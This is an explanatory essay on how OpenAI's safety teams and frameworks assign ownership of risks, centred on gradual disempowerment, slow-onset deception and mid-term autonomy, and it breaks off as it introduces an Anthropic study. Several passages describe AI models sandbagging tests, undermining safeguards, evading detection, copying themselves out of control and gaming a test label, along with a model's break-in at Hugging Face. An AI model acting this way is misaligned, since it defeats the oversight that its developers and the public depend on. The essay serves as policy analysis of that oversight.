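# How dividing AI safety work by time horizon can leave some risks without an owner

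## How labs divide safety work, and what it means to own a risk

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are often called "labs". A lab can divide the work of keeping its models from causing harm among its staff by kind of danger, by stage in a model's life, or by how far off the danger seems. In 2023 OpenAI mostly divided it by time. One group covered the models that customers already used. Another covered the next frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A third covered superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than humans.

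OpenAI has reorganized its safety work more than once since then, but the arrangement raised a lasting question about whether a risk that doesn't fit a single time period could end up with no team. One candidate is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI. Another is deception that appears or worsens slowly, over a long task or several generations of models. A third is an AI system autonomous enough to do serious harm without direction but well short of superintelligence. Judging whether these risks lack an owner requires knowing what the teams took on and what it would mean for a team to own a risk.

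### The three teams of 2023

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team first, in July 2023. "Alignment" is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the team a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, head of alignment, would lead the team, with 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by the time of the announcement. The team planned to build an "automated alignment researcher", an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research, and use it to work on aligning superintelligence. To build it, they needed a way to train AI on tasks that people struggle to judge, and ways to check the result. They also planned to train some misaligned models deliberately, to test whether their techniques detected them. They would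 consider the problem solved only if the evidence convinced other researchers.

OpenAI's Preparedness team followed in October, led by Aleksander Mądry. Its job was to track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks, from models of the near future up to those with "AGI-level" capabilities (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work). It started with four areas: personalized persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that copy themselves and adapt without help. The team also had to write a policy, which OpenAI (2023) published in December as the Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, the team would regularly run evaluations, update a scorecard of risk levels, and send a monthly report to the company's leadership and board. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry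 (2023) told a US Senate forum that the discussion of catastrophic risk should move from hypothetical scenarios to measurements.

Less has been published about Safety Systems. SiliconANGLE (2023) described its job as handling possible abuses and risks of current models such as ChatGPT, and *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* mentions user privacy and false information. In the framework, OpenAI also expected the team to help Preparedness build systems for detecting misuse in the real world. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* reproduced OpenAI's diagram of the three teams and sorted them by type of model.

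### Why a lab would divide by horizon

OpenAI had split its alignment work along similar lines before. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told Filan (2023) that the alignment team had two halves in 2022. "Practical alignment" worked on the company's most capable models, GPT-4 in particular, and "scalable alignment" worked on problems that had not yet arisen. After ChatGPT became a big product, the practical work spread to other teams and grew, by Leike's estimate, to more than a hundred people and possibly several hundred. Scalable alignment became Superalignment, which had about 20 people.

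That difference in size may be one reason to keep the two separate. If 20 researchers working on a problem that is years away share a group with a hundred people improving a product that customers are waiting for, the researchers will tend to get drawn into product work. This is partly an inference, since Leike spoke more about focus than about protecting the researchers' time. But he did worry that money would influence safety decisions. He imagined a lab holding back a model worth a billion dollars a week while its experts kept getting inconclusive results.

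The methods differ too. OpenAI aligned ChatGPT largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. This only works if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Leike expected it to fail for systems whose work humans can't follow in detail, so Superalignment studied ways of using AI to help people judge AI. The two kinds of work also differ in how much capability they can give up for safety. A safer chatbot that is noticeably less capable will struggle in the market. An automated alignment researcher doesn't have to compete there, and Leike was content for it to be less capable than it could be, provided people could trust it.

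The teams also differed in urgency. Abuse of a live product needs an immediate response, while the Superalignment team had four years for its work. Preparedness fell between the two because, as OpenAI reasoned in its Preparedness Framework, safeguards such as hardened security take time to build, so someone must forecast dangerous capabilities before they arrive.

Research on systems that don't exist yet can become impossible to test or of no use to product teams. Leike's answer was that Superalignment's techniques ought to help align GPT-5, which would show whether the work was any good. OpenAI also created a Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, to review evidence of catastrophic risk and recommend what to do. The arrangement was sensible on paper, and the case for some separation seems strong, but the way OpenAI divided the work was a problem.

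### Two principles in one division

OpenAI now separates several kinds of failure without regard to when they might occur. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, misuse means people applying AI in ways that violate laws and democratic values, from phishing to censorship. This includes both a scammer using a chatbot today and a dictator who might one day use a superintelligence. Misalignment means an AI system acting out of line with the relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. Societal disruption covers the side effects of rapid change, such as inequality or shifts in social norms.

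In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023), the head of Preparedness, sorted OpenAI's 2023 safety teams by who does the harm. Safety Systems dealt with bad people exploiting OpenAI's own systems, and Superalignment with bad AIs harming people. Preparedness covered the remaining case, bad people doing bad things with AI. On this account, the line between Safety Systems and Preparedness has little to do with time.

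For most risks the two ways of sorting give the same answer. They come apart at the edges. Suppose a model already on sale starts deceiving its users. By date, that belongs to Safety Systems. By type of harm, it belongs to Superalignment, whose researchers were busy with systems nobody had built yet. Setting type of harm against date, and filling in the teams from OpenAI's statements of 2023, gives roughly this:

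| | Current models | Next frontier models | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Safety Systems | Preparedness | No team named |
| Misalignment | Many teams, after "practical alignment" dispersed | Preparedness, for autonomy and deception tests | Superalignment |
| Societal disruption | "Existing work", no team named | Preparedness, for persuasion only | No team named |

The bottom row is the emptiest, but not because work was divided by time horizon. Leike told Filan that Superalignment covered only the technical problem of aligning an AI system with a set of human values. He also described a future in which AI faithfully serves corporations that are themselves out of line with human interests, and everything goes wrong while the economic figures look good. He thought preventing this was important but outside his team's scope. When OpenAI announced the team, it said that other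 work at the company addressed risks such as economic disruption and overreliance on AI, but it didn't say who was doing that work.

OpenAI expected some gaps. It conceded in the framework that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and told its Preparedness team to look for "unknown unknowns" and argue for adding them. The team also held a public contest, with $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best ideas. According to OpenAI, about 70% of entrants stressed AI's power to help malicious people persuade others, and one winner described how to set off a financial crisis in a strategically important country. Because the contest asked for catastrophic misuse, it was a good way to find new malicious uses of AI but a poor way to find harms that nobody intends.

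OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) instead sorts by stage of a model's life: research, then internal deployment (the lab's own use of the model), then release to outside users.

### Four tests of ownership

A team can have a subject in its name and no means of doing anything about it, so a job title is too little to count as ownership. A more demanding definition has four tests:

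1. A named team or person is responsible for the risk.
2. There is a threat model, a written account of how the harm could come about: who or what causes it, by what steps, and how bad it would be.
3. Someone measures how close the danger has come.
4. Someone has the authority to act on the result.

Help with biological weapons passes all four at OpenAI.

In 2023, OpenAI's named team was Preparedness. When the company advertised for a new head of preparedness two years later, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the job included developing threat models, running capability evaluations and setting risk thresholds, so one person would be responsible for much of the process. The arrangement changed again in 2026. A company spokesperson disputed the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but said that biological and chemical work has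 its own research leader, who reports to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. That leader's name is not public.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the document, has two levels in its threat model. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could have managed with the tools of 2021. OpenAI expects this to make attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups more frequent. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can carry out the whole engineering of a biological threat with no human involved. OpenAI put the possible toll at this level in the millions. These thresholds are judgments, and OpenAI has changed them. In the 2023 version, any novel threat developed by an expert with a model's help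 counted as High, and OpenAI called its levels "speculative".

For measurement, OpenAI uses automated tests that specialists wrote, covering five stages in the creation of a biological threat, from first idea to release. Some test whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory work or use relevant tools, such as online ordering of materials. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker might find a way around refusals. If the scores leave doubt, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", which may mean outside experts probing the model or a study in a real laboratory. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may later get more out of the same model.

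The risk passes the fourth test, authority, through a chain of people, and a great deal depends on OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate. A model at High can't go to outside users until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and at Critical the company has committed to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. The people who test the model can't impose either restriction. They report to the Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation to leadership. Leadership then decides, accepts whatever risk remains and pays for the safeguards. It can also decide without the advisory group, and the board can reverse its decision.

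The company does act on this risk. In May 2026, OpenAI opened its biology model to vetted developers and US government partners, as described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. This matches one of the framework's safeguards, which is to reserve strong capabilities for users the company has reason to trust. The framework's details may change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after a model called Astra neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

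### Risks that only look unowned

Some neglected risks have an owner who lacks money or influence. OpenAI's Superalignment team had leaders, a written plan and a promise of computing power. But Okemwa recounts in *OpenAI forms a new safety team led by CEO Sam Altman* that Leike, on leaving in 2024, complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Redrawing the organization chart would not help a team in that position, which needs a bigger budget or a more attentive chief executive.

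Other risks have several owners. In 2023, a model's ability to copy itself out of the lab's control was a concern for three teams. Preparedness had a Critical threshold for it, Leike of Superalignment named it as one of the main dangers of misaligned AI, and the Security team had to build the barriers against it. This overlap can be healthy, since one team may catch what another misses. It leaves a gap only when each team assumes another will act.

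A lab may also decide that a risk belongs largely to someone else. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. OpenAI says nobody can fully study this risk outside a classified setting, and it plans to consult the US government on how to assess it. Persuasion is a less clear case. OpenAI dropped it from the framework in 2025 under criteria introduced that year, arguing that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", but kept its own usage rules and its investigations of influence campaigns. A government agency can accept a task and later be checked on whether it did the work, but society at large has no single body that can do the same. Until a particular body takes on a risk left to society, it is hard to tell that risk apart from one with no owner.

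Public documents can't settle every case because they leave out informal responsibility, such as the engineer whom everyone consults about a certain failure, or a manager who has quietly taken on a problem. More than a hundred people did practical alignment work in 2023 without a single team for it. Even documents written for regulators can lack the necessary detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, has a section on who is responsible for managing risk, but it lists only two legal entities and a board of directors, with no owner for each risk. A missing name is therefore weak evidence that nobody is responsible, and being named on a chart is also weak evidence that someone is doing the work. According to The Next Web, OpenAI did not publicly name the executive over its biological and cyber work until August 2026, while disputing a news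 report.

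## How written criteria decide which risks are tracked

The risk that AI helps people make biological weapons has an owner at OpenAI largely because the company's Preparedness Framework lists it. The framework names a few dangerous capabilities, called tracked categories, which OpenAI measures whenever it releases a major new model. The April 2025 version has three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means AI speeding up AI research. It was the first version with explicit criteria for what goes on the list, so readers can check whether a slow or diffuse risk would qualify.

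### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets all five of these:

1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or borrow tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm.
3. **Severe.** There is a plausible threat model in which the harm is severe.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
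5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Once the outcome happens, people feel the severe harm immediately, or the harm is inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

"Severe" here means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. A risk that doesn't meet the criteria may therefore still have people working on it, but it has no threshold that can delay a release.

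The criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework, leave a lot to judgment. OpenAI says only that it "may decide" to monitor a capability that presents a real risk. The criteria cover capabilities, meaning things a model can do alone or help someone do. If a harm comes from how many people use AI and what they stop doing for themselves, someone has to describe it as a capability before the criteria can apply.

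### What tracking brings

OpenAI writes a threat model for each tracked category and sets the High and Critical thresholds. Its Safety Advisory Group must approve the threat model. Testing covers every frontier model the company plans to release, agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance, and big changes to existing models, such as letting customers retrain them. The results go to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report. A separate Safeguards Report describes how the harm could still happen, which protections would stop it and how well they work. OpenAI has committed to publishing its findings for major releases.

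OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a recent example. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. In one cybersecurity test, experts told Astra to break into a widely used web browser and gave it no hints. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

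On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical and began requiring monitoring whenever the model used tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Because of the rating, many Astra jobs also stopped until they could meet a stricter security standard. Some other pauses that summer followed a break-in by a different OpenAI model at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the rating doesn't explain every pause.

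The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model, but OpenAI came closer to slowing down. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted its largest training run on August 28. This may be consistent with the rule, since the halt ends once the safeguards are specified, but much depends on the company's own view of when that has happened.

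The three categories also trigger different protections. A High rating in biology requires safeguards against misuse, while a High rating in self-improvement requires only better security. Cybersecurity is the only category where a High rating directly requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and inside the company these apply only to large-scale use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, describes the 2025 version as more sensibly organized than its predecessor and praises its attention to misalignment inside the company. But OpenAI generally doesn't say how confident it must be that a safeguard works, and the commentary concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems a fair reading of the text, although Astra shows that a rating can still take a lot of the company's time and money.

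### What a research category brings

OpenAI also has five research categories for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't meet the criteria for tracking. Two concern a model's autonomy, meaning its ability to carry out long tasks without direction and to survive and copy itself without help. Two concern deception, which covers deliberately doing badly on tests and undermining safeguards. The fifth is nuclear and radiological weapons.

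For research categories, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on better measurements and publish summaries where feasible. The advisory group receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes to company practice. But these categories have no High or Critical thresholds of their own, OpenAI does not commit to testing for them at every release, and no result in one can stop a release by itself.

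Risks outside the tracked categories can still matter indirectly. OpenAI's planned response to long-range autonomy is to require a safeguards report on misalignment if a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked category. Something similar happened with Astra, when OpenAI gave both its cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously as reasons the framework required safeguards for internal use. An equally autonomous model that was poor at hacking and biology would not have triggered the same requirement. Such a model may be unlikely, since these abilities tend to improve together, but protection against autonomy still depends on the model also posing a different danger.

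By the four tests of ownership, a risk in a research category has someone working on its threat model and measurements, but mostly lacks anyone with the authority to act on it. A risk on neither list lacks even the promise of research. This can perpetuate itself, because OpenAI needs a threat model and a workable test before it will track a risk, and a risk that nobody studies will have neither. OpenAI can break this loop by making a risk a research category, but it hasn't done so for gradual disempowerment.

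### Three candidates against the criteria

OpenAI hasn't published an assessment of gradual disempowerment under the five criteria, and it has explained only some of its reasoning about deception and autonomy. Most of the verdicts below are therefore inferences from the wording of the criteria.

| Criterion | Gradual disempowerment | Slow-onset deception | Mid-term autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Doubtful: there is a pathway, but it runs through many people's choices and no single capability | Passes: a model could weaken safeguards little by little | Passes: a model could carry out a cyberattack without direction |
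| Measurable | Fails for now: testing a model can't show how much people have handed over | Doubtful: one test at one moment can miss it | Doubtful: OpenAI calls the threat models immature |
| Severe | Doubtful: loss of influence is neither a death nor an economic loss | Passes if the deception enables another severe harm | Passes if the model can do something dangerous enough |
| Net new | Probably passes | Passes | Passes |
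| Instantaneous or irremediable | Could pass as irremediable | Could pass if discovery comes too late | Usually passes: people would feel a major attack at once |

Gradual disempowerment may not meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which is based on deaths, injuries and economic damage. In Jan Leike's scenario, AI faithfully serves misaligned corporations while the economic figures look good, and none of these harms might occur for a long time. A country whose citizens had lost all real say over their government, but whose economy was growing, would not clearly meet the definition. It is plausible that people without influence will eventually suffer deaths or losses on the required scale, but assuming this adds another speculative step to a threat model that already has many.

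Measurement is probably the biggest obstacle for all three risks, though how big depends on how strictly OpenAI applies the criterion. In biology, OpenAI applies it fairly loosely. To judge whether Astra could help an expert design a new pathogen, OpenAI used several indirect tests. One asked the model to predict how small changes to SHP2, a well-studied human protein, would affect its function. The company set a provisional threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that choosing one was difficult. It also retired an older test after noticing that some versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a label in the test's software.

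The biology tests are still useful, because a rough test of a very dangerous capability is much better than no test. If a provisional threshold on a protein-prediction task is good enough for biology, it's hard to see why OpenAI should need much better measurements of autonomy before tracking it. The company could choose a set of long tasks, ask experts what score would be worrying, and revise that threshold as it learned more.

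This argument is much weaker for gradual disempowerment. The harm depends on what companies, courts and ministries have handed over to AI and whether they could take it back, and even a better test of a model before release wouldn't show that. A lab could learn part of it from usage data, and a government could learn more by surveying its own agencies. To use either source, OpenAI would have to broaden what it counts as a measurement, because its criterion refers to capability evaluations.

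Slow-onset deception falls between the two. It is a property of the model, so a test could in principle find it, but a single test on release day is poorly suited to detecting behavior that only appears over months or across several generations.

### Does "instantaneous or irremediable" exclude slow harms?

Slow harms can meet this criterion, despite its name, because the definition concerns what happens once the outcome is "realized". A harm that takes 20 years to build up can still qualify if the final outcome can't be undone. For example, if people gradually lost control of the state and ended up with no means of regaining it, the outcome would be irremediable however long it took.

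OpenAI has itself relied on this part of the criterion. It justified tracking AI self-improvement by calling it a "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk", without claiming that the harm would be instantaneous. One sign of Critical self-improvement is a model that produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. This is fast for social change but not instantaneous, and OpenAI still seems to have considered the harm potentially irremediable.

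It is hard to show early on that a slow harm has no remedy. While the handovers to AI are small, each looks reversible, because a company can rehire the staff it let go and a parliament can take back a decision it delegated. A skeptic could correctly say every year that remedies still exist, until the year they no longer do. Slow harms are therefore at a disadvantage even though the criteria's wording covers them, because the evidence that they qualify may arrive too late for anyone to prepare.

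OpenAI also didn't mention how quickly harm would arrive when it explained why it left some risks out. It said the threat models for its two autonomy categories were not mature enough, cited secrecy for nuclear weapons, and referred to its definition of severe harm for persuasion. The requirements that a harm be measurable and counted in deaths or dollars seem to exclude more risks than the timing requirement does.

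### Why persuasion left the list

OpenAI's first safety framework tracked persuasion as a risk category. At the Critical level, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. According to the same article, OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, so a high enough persuasion score could have blocked a release. Under the revised framework, a persuasion score can no longer block one.

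OpenAI argued that persuasion needs solutions from society as a whole. As examples, it pointed to its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state bills on the subject in Florida and California. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would also handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying.

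OpenAI's other reason was that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It didn't say which criteria they failed. Severity is the most likely, because the same sentence refers to the framework's definition of severe harm. Election interference could do enormous political damage without killing thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Persuasion might also not count as net new, because propaganda and fraud are very old, although AI could make them much cheaper. Measurability seems less likely to be the reason, because OpenAI had already asked its Preparedness team to evaluate persuasion.

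The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that many problems of persuasion need a response from society, but didn't think that relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He also asked OpenAI's own model o3, which recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a research category. That answer is weak evidence, but Mowshowitz's appeal to the old Critical threshold is a good argument, because a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would be dangerous in ways that labels on media can't fix. For instance, it could persuade power station staff to hand over their passwords.

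OpenAI's framework still covers a small part of the risk from persuasion, because its definition of long-range autonomy includes tricking people when a task such as a cyberattack requires it. OpenAI's preference for monitoring influence campaigns after release also makes some sense, since a single persuasive paragraph looks harmless until someone notices a thousand accounts posting versions of it. It is less clear why persuasion couldn't at least become a research category. OpenAI said it would keep studying its models' persuasive abilities, which is most of what that status involves. With persuasion outside the framework, however, OpenAI has no commitment to bring the results to the Safety Advisory Group.

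### Manipulation and loss of control in the 2026 framework

About a year later, OpenAI covered persuasion again in a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28, 2026. OpenAI said there that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer framework has four risk categories. Two of them, cyber offense and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, mostly repeat the earlier framework. The other two are harmful manipulation and loss of control.

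Harmful manipulation means the strategic distortion of human behavior, including election interference and coordinated campaigns to undermine democracy. Making it a category is a step toward giving the risk an owner, but OpenAI has not developed the category much. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for the other three categories, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. Manipulation also lacks the tiers that the other three use to describe increasingly dangerous models. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" because the risk area is so new, which is slightly odd because the company already had thresholds for persuasion in 2023.

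Loss of control means that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For this risk, the 2026 framework covers more of the range between a tool and a superintelligence than the tracked categories do. At its middle tier, a model roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. For example, it might insert flaws in software that expert reviewers miss. Both mid-term autonomy and slow-onset deception could fall under this tier. However, OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory too, except where they concern self-improvement.

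Gradual disempowerment still fits the framework poorly. People could keep the ability to shut down each model yet depend on AI so heavily that they never use it. The harm also doesn't require manipulation, since a company or ministry may willingly hand over decisions because AI makes them more cheaply. Some versions would involve models that resist shutdown or campaigns that mislead voters, and the framework would cover those parts, but the rest would have no obvious place in it.

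### How a single-incident bar treats harm that adds up

The 2026 framework has a much lower severity bar than the 2025 one. Its systemic risks include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, one of the laws OpenAI wrote the framework to satisfy, uses the same figures but also counts serious injuries.

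The words "single incident" can exclude harms that accumulate. An AI system that causes one accident killing 51 people meets the threshold. If a flaw in the same system contributes to 5,000 deaths over a year, one at a time and in different places, and each death is a separate incident, none of them meets it. The total would still reach the "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't require the deaths to come from one event. So although its severity threshold is far higher, the Preparedness Framework can include accumulating harms that the single-incident rule leaves out, at least on severity.

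OpenAI doesn't say in its published framework whether an incident is the release of a flawed system or each occasion on which the flaw hurts someone. All 5,000 deaths belong to one incident under the first interpretation, but not under the second. The first interpretation is natural when there is a single identifiable mistake, like a bad update. It works less well for gradual disempowerment, where thousands of organizations make separate and individually reasonable decisions, and there may be no mistake.

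OpenAI defines systemic risk as including foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from its most advanced models, and gives the single-incident figures as one kind of risk that qualifies. It also says that "systemic" covers both catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under the EU AI Act. The EU definition is broader because it includes negative effects on fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale, and does not require the harm to come from one event.

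A harm that builds up slowly can be a systemic risk under OpenAI's definition without meeting the single-incident bar. But OpenAI lists four categories that the framework "currently addresses", and a slow harm outside those four could meet the definition and still have no tier or test.

### The EU code's list

OpenAI's four categories match the risks specified in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess all four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. This requirement probably explains why manipulation returned at OpenAI after the company had removed persuasion under its own criteria.

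Signatories to the code also commit to looking for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Gradual disempowerment could qualify as a risk to society as a whole. But a company must always assess the four specified risks, while it has to assess any other risk only if it first identifies that risk itself. The company therefore has considerable discretion over risks that don't fit well into its existing categories.

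Putting a risk on a mandatory list isn't enough either. The EU list led OpenAI to include manipulation in its paperwork before it led to a way to measure the danger. OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring for manipulation after release, and has no risk tier for it that would require holding a model back.

### Revisions by December 2026

When OpenAI wrote the 2025 Preparedness Framework, it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before the update. In September 2026, OpenAI was still assessing Astra on the three tracked categories from April 2025, and it released the model under that framework.

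In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite of the framework as already in progress. OpenAI said more cautiously that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and to reflect what future models can do and where they operate. It does not appear to have published a new version of either framework by early December 2026. The plans it announced in August concern monitoring, alignment and security for more capable models. OpenAI did not mention changing the five criteria or bringing persuasion back as a tracked category.

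## Gradual disempowerment

OpenAI has no test or threshold for gradual disempowerment, and either would be hard to devise because of how the harm would come about. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) named the idea and gave the best-known argument for it. Most earlier accounts of catastrophe involved an AI system seizing control quickly, but in gradual disempowerment people lose their influence as a side effect of handing over work to AI.

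### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is deliberate control, such as voting. But institutions also need people to do the work, and this gives them a reason to keep people reasonably content. The argument has six steps:

1. Markets, governments and other large social systems serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
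2. People keep them in line deliberately, through votes and purchases, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human labor and thought.
3. As AI takes over the labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
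5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one makes the others worse.
6. If they all keep drifting, people end up unable to command resources or change outcomes, and perhaps unable to secure what they need to survive.

The argument doesn't require superintelligence or an AI with hostile aims, but it depends on the second step being right about how much institutions behave well because they need people. This is hard to check because nobody has seen a large society that could do without its people. States that live on oil revenue may be the nearest comparison. Some political scientists argue that these governments answer less to their citizens because they don't need to tax them, though others dispute this. The comparison is only partial, since even an oil state needs soldiers and clerks.

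### The economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to illustrate how the economy responds to what people want. People want coffee and can pay for it, so farmers, shippers and cafés supply it without anyone ordering them to. But most people's spending money comes from wages. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink as a share of the economy, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. A business could grow by selling to other businesses that run on AI and mostly buy electricity, chips and land. A hillside might then be worth more for solar panels than for coffee. Employees can also refuse to do something harmful or tell a journalist about it, and a company would no longer face that check if it replaced them with obedient software.

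Culture has also depended on people, because until recently they made every song, sermon and news story, and others had to like it enough to pass it on. This is a rough safeguard, since ideas that badly harm the people who hold them tend to spread less well. AI can now write the material, choose who sees it and discuss it with the audience, so ideas could spread whether or not they're good for anyone. The case seems weaker here than for the economy, because harmful ideas spread widely long before AI, and companies will compete for people's attention as long as people have money.

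Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures policy team, has made much the same argument about the state. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) argues that political power has always rested on the cooperation of large numbers of people. Rulers needed soldiers and police to enforce their decisions, officials to carry them out and taxpayers to fund it all. If autonomous weapons replace the soldiers, AI replaces the officials and the revenue comes from data centers, a government may no longer have to bargain with its population. Ball thinks this could happen even if "the routine of voting" continues.

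Losses in one area also make losses in the others harder to repair. People who have lost their wages might look to the state for redistribution, but a state that no longer depends on them has less reason to provide it. Companies that earn most of their money without human workers can spend some of it on lobbying and media, which affect both the law and what voters consider normal. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that checks and balances would be enough. Courts, legislatures and the press can correct one another when one fails, but here they could all weaken together.

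### A worked example

In a hypothetical country, the government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages and on what people buy with them. If every worker went on strike for a month, the government would lose about 5% of a year's revenue (a twelfth of 60%) and most of the country would come to a halt, so ministers try hard not to provoke such a strike.

Over the next 15 years, companies replace most of their office staff with AI, usually because a competitor already has. Taxes based on wages fall to 20% of revenue, and five data center operators pay 50%. The finance ministry starts using AI to draft the budget. At first officials check every line, but the drafts are good, so the checks get shorter. People who used to read about the budget in a newspaper now ask an AI assistant what it means for them.

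Then a drought cuts the supply of hydroelectric power, and the government must ration electricity for either homes or data centers. A month-long strike would now cost less than 2% of yearly revenue and would stop much less of the economy. If the data center operators moved abroad, the government would lose half its revenue and the AI services its ministries run on. Ministers who would once have protected households now have strong reasons to protect the data centers, and an honest AI adviser might well recommend doing so. Voters can still remove the government, but the next one will face the same potential losses.

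At several points, this country could have taxed the operators more heavily while it still had other revenue, or kept enough officials who knew how to write a budget. But nobody had to decide whether AI should run the country, so there was no obvious moment to object.

### Why testing models doesn't find it

A lab's safety teams would see little to worry about in this country. A release test might show that the model drafts budgets well, which is what the customer is paying for. Staff looking for misuse would see a ministry and several thousand companies keeping to the rules, and researchers checking for misalignment would find that the model follows its instructions. If the lab withdrew the model anyway, the ministry could buy a similar one from a competitor.

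*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many AI systems and no single defining event. Small disruptions accumulate and weaken society until something sets off a crisis. A society can also grow more reliant on AI for years without any model becoming more capable.

The armed forces are a narrower setting, where it should be easier to say who is in command. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might cede authority there before anyone detects the small losses of control that led to it. The paper calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and suggests that studies that track the same systems over time might give some warning.

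Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring society itself, including the share of income that goes to human labor, AI's part in large corporate decisions, how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, and how far governments rely on AI to make law and provide security. Statistics offices are better placed than labs to collect most of these figures. Even complete data wouldn't provide a threshold, because nobody knows where the tipping points are. Kulveit and colleagues list finding them as a research priority, along with distinguishing AI use that strengthens people from AI use that displaces them.

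### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

The first large study of real conversations was Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026). It analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the company's AI model, from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

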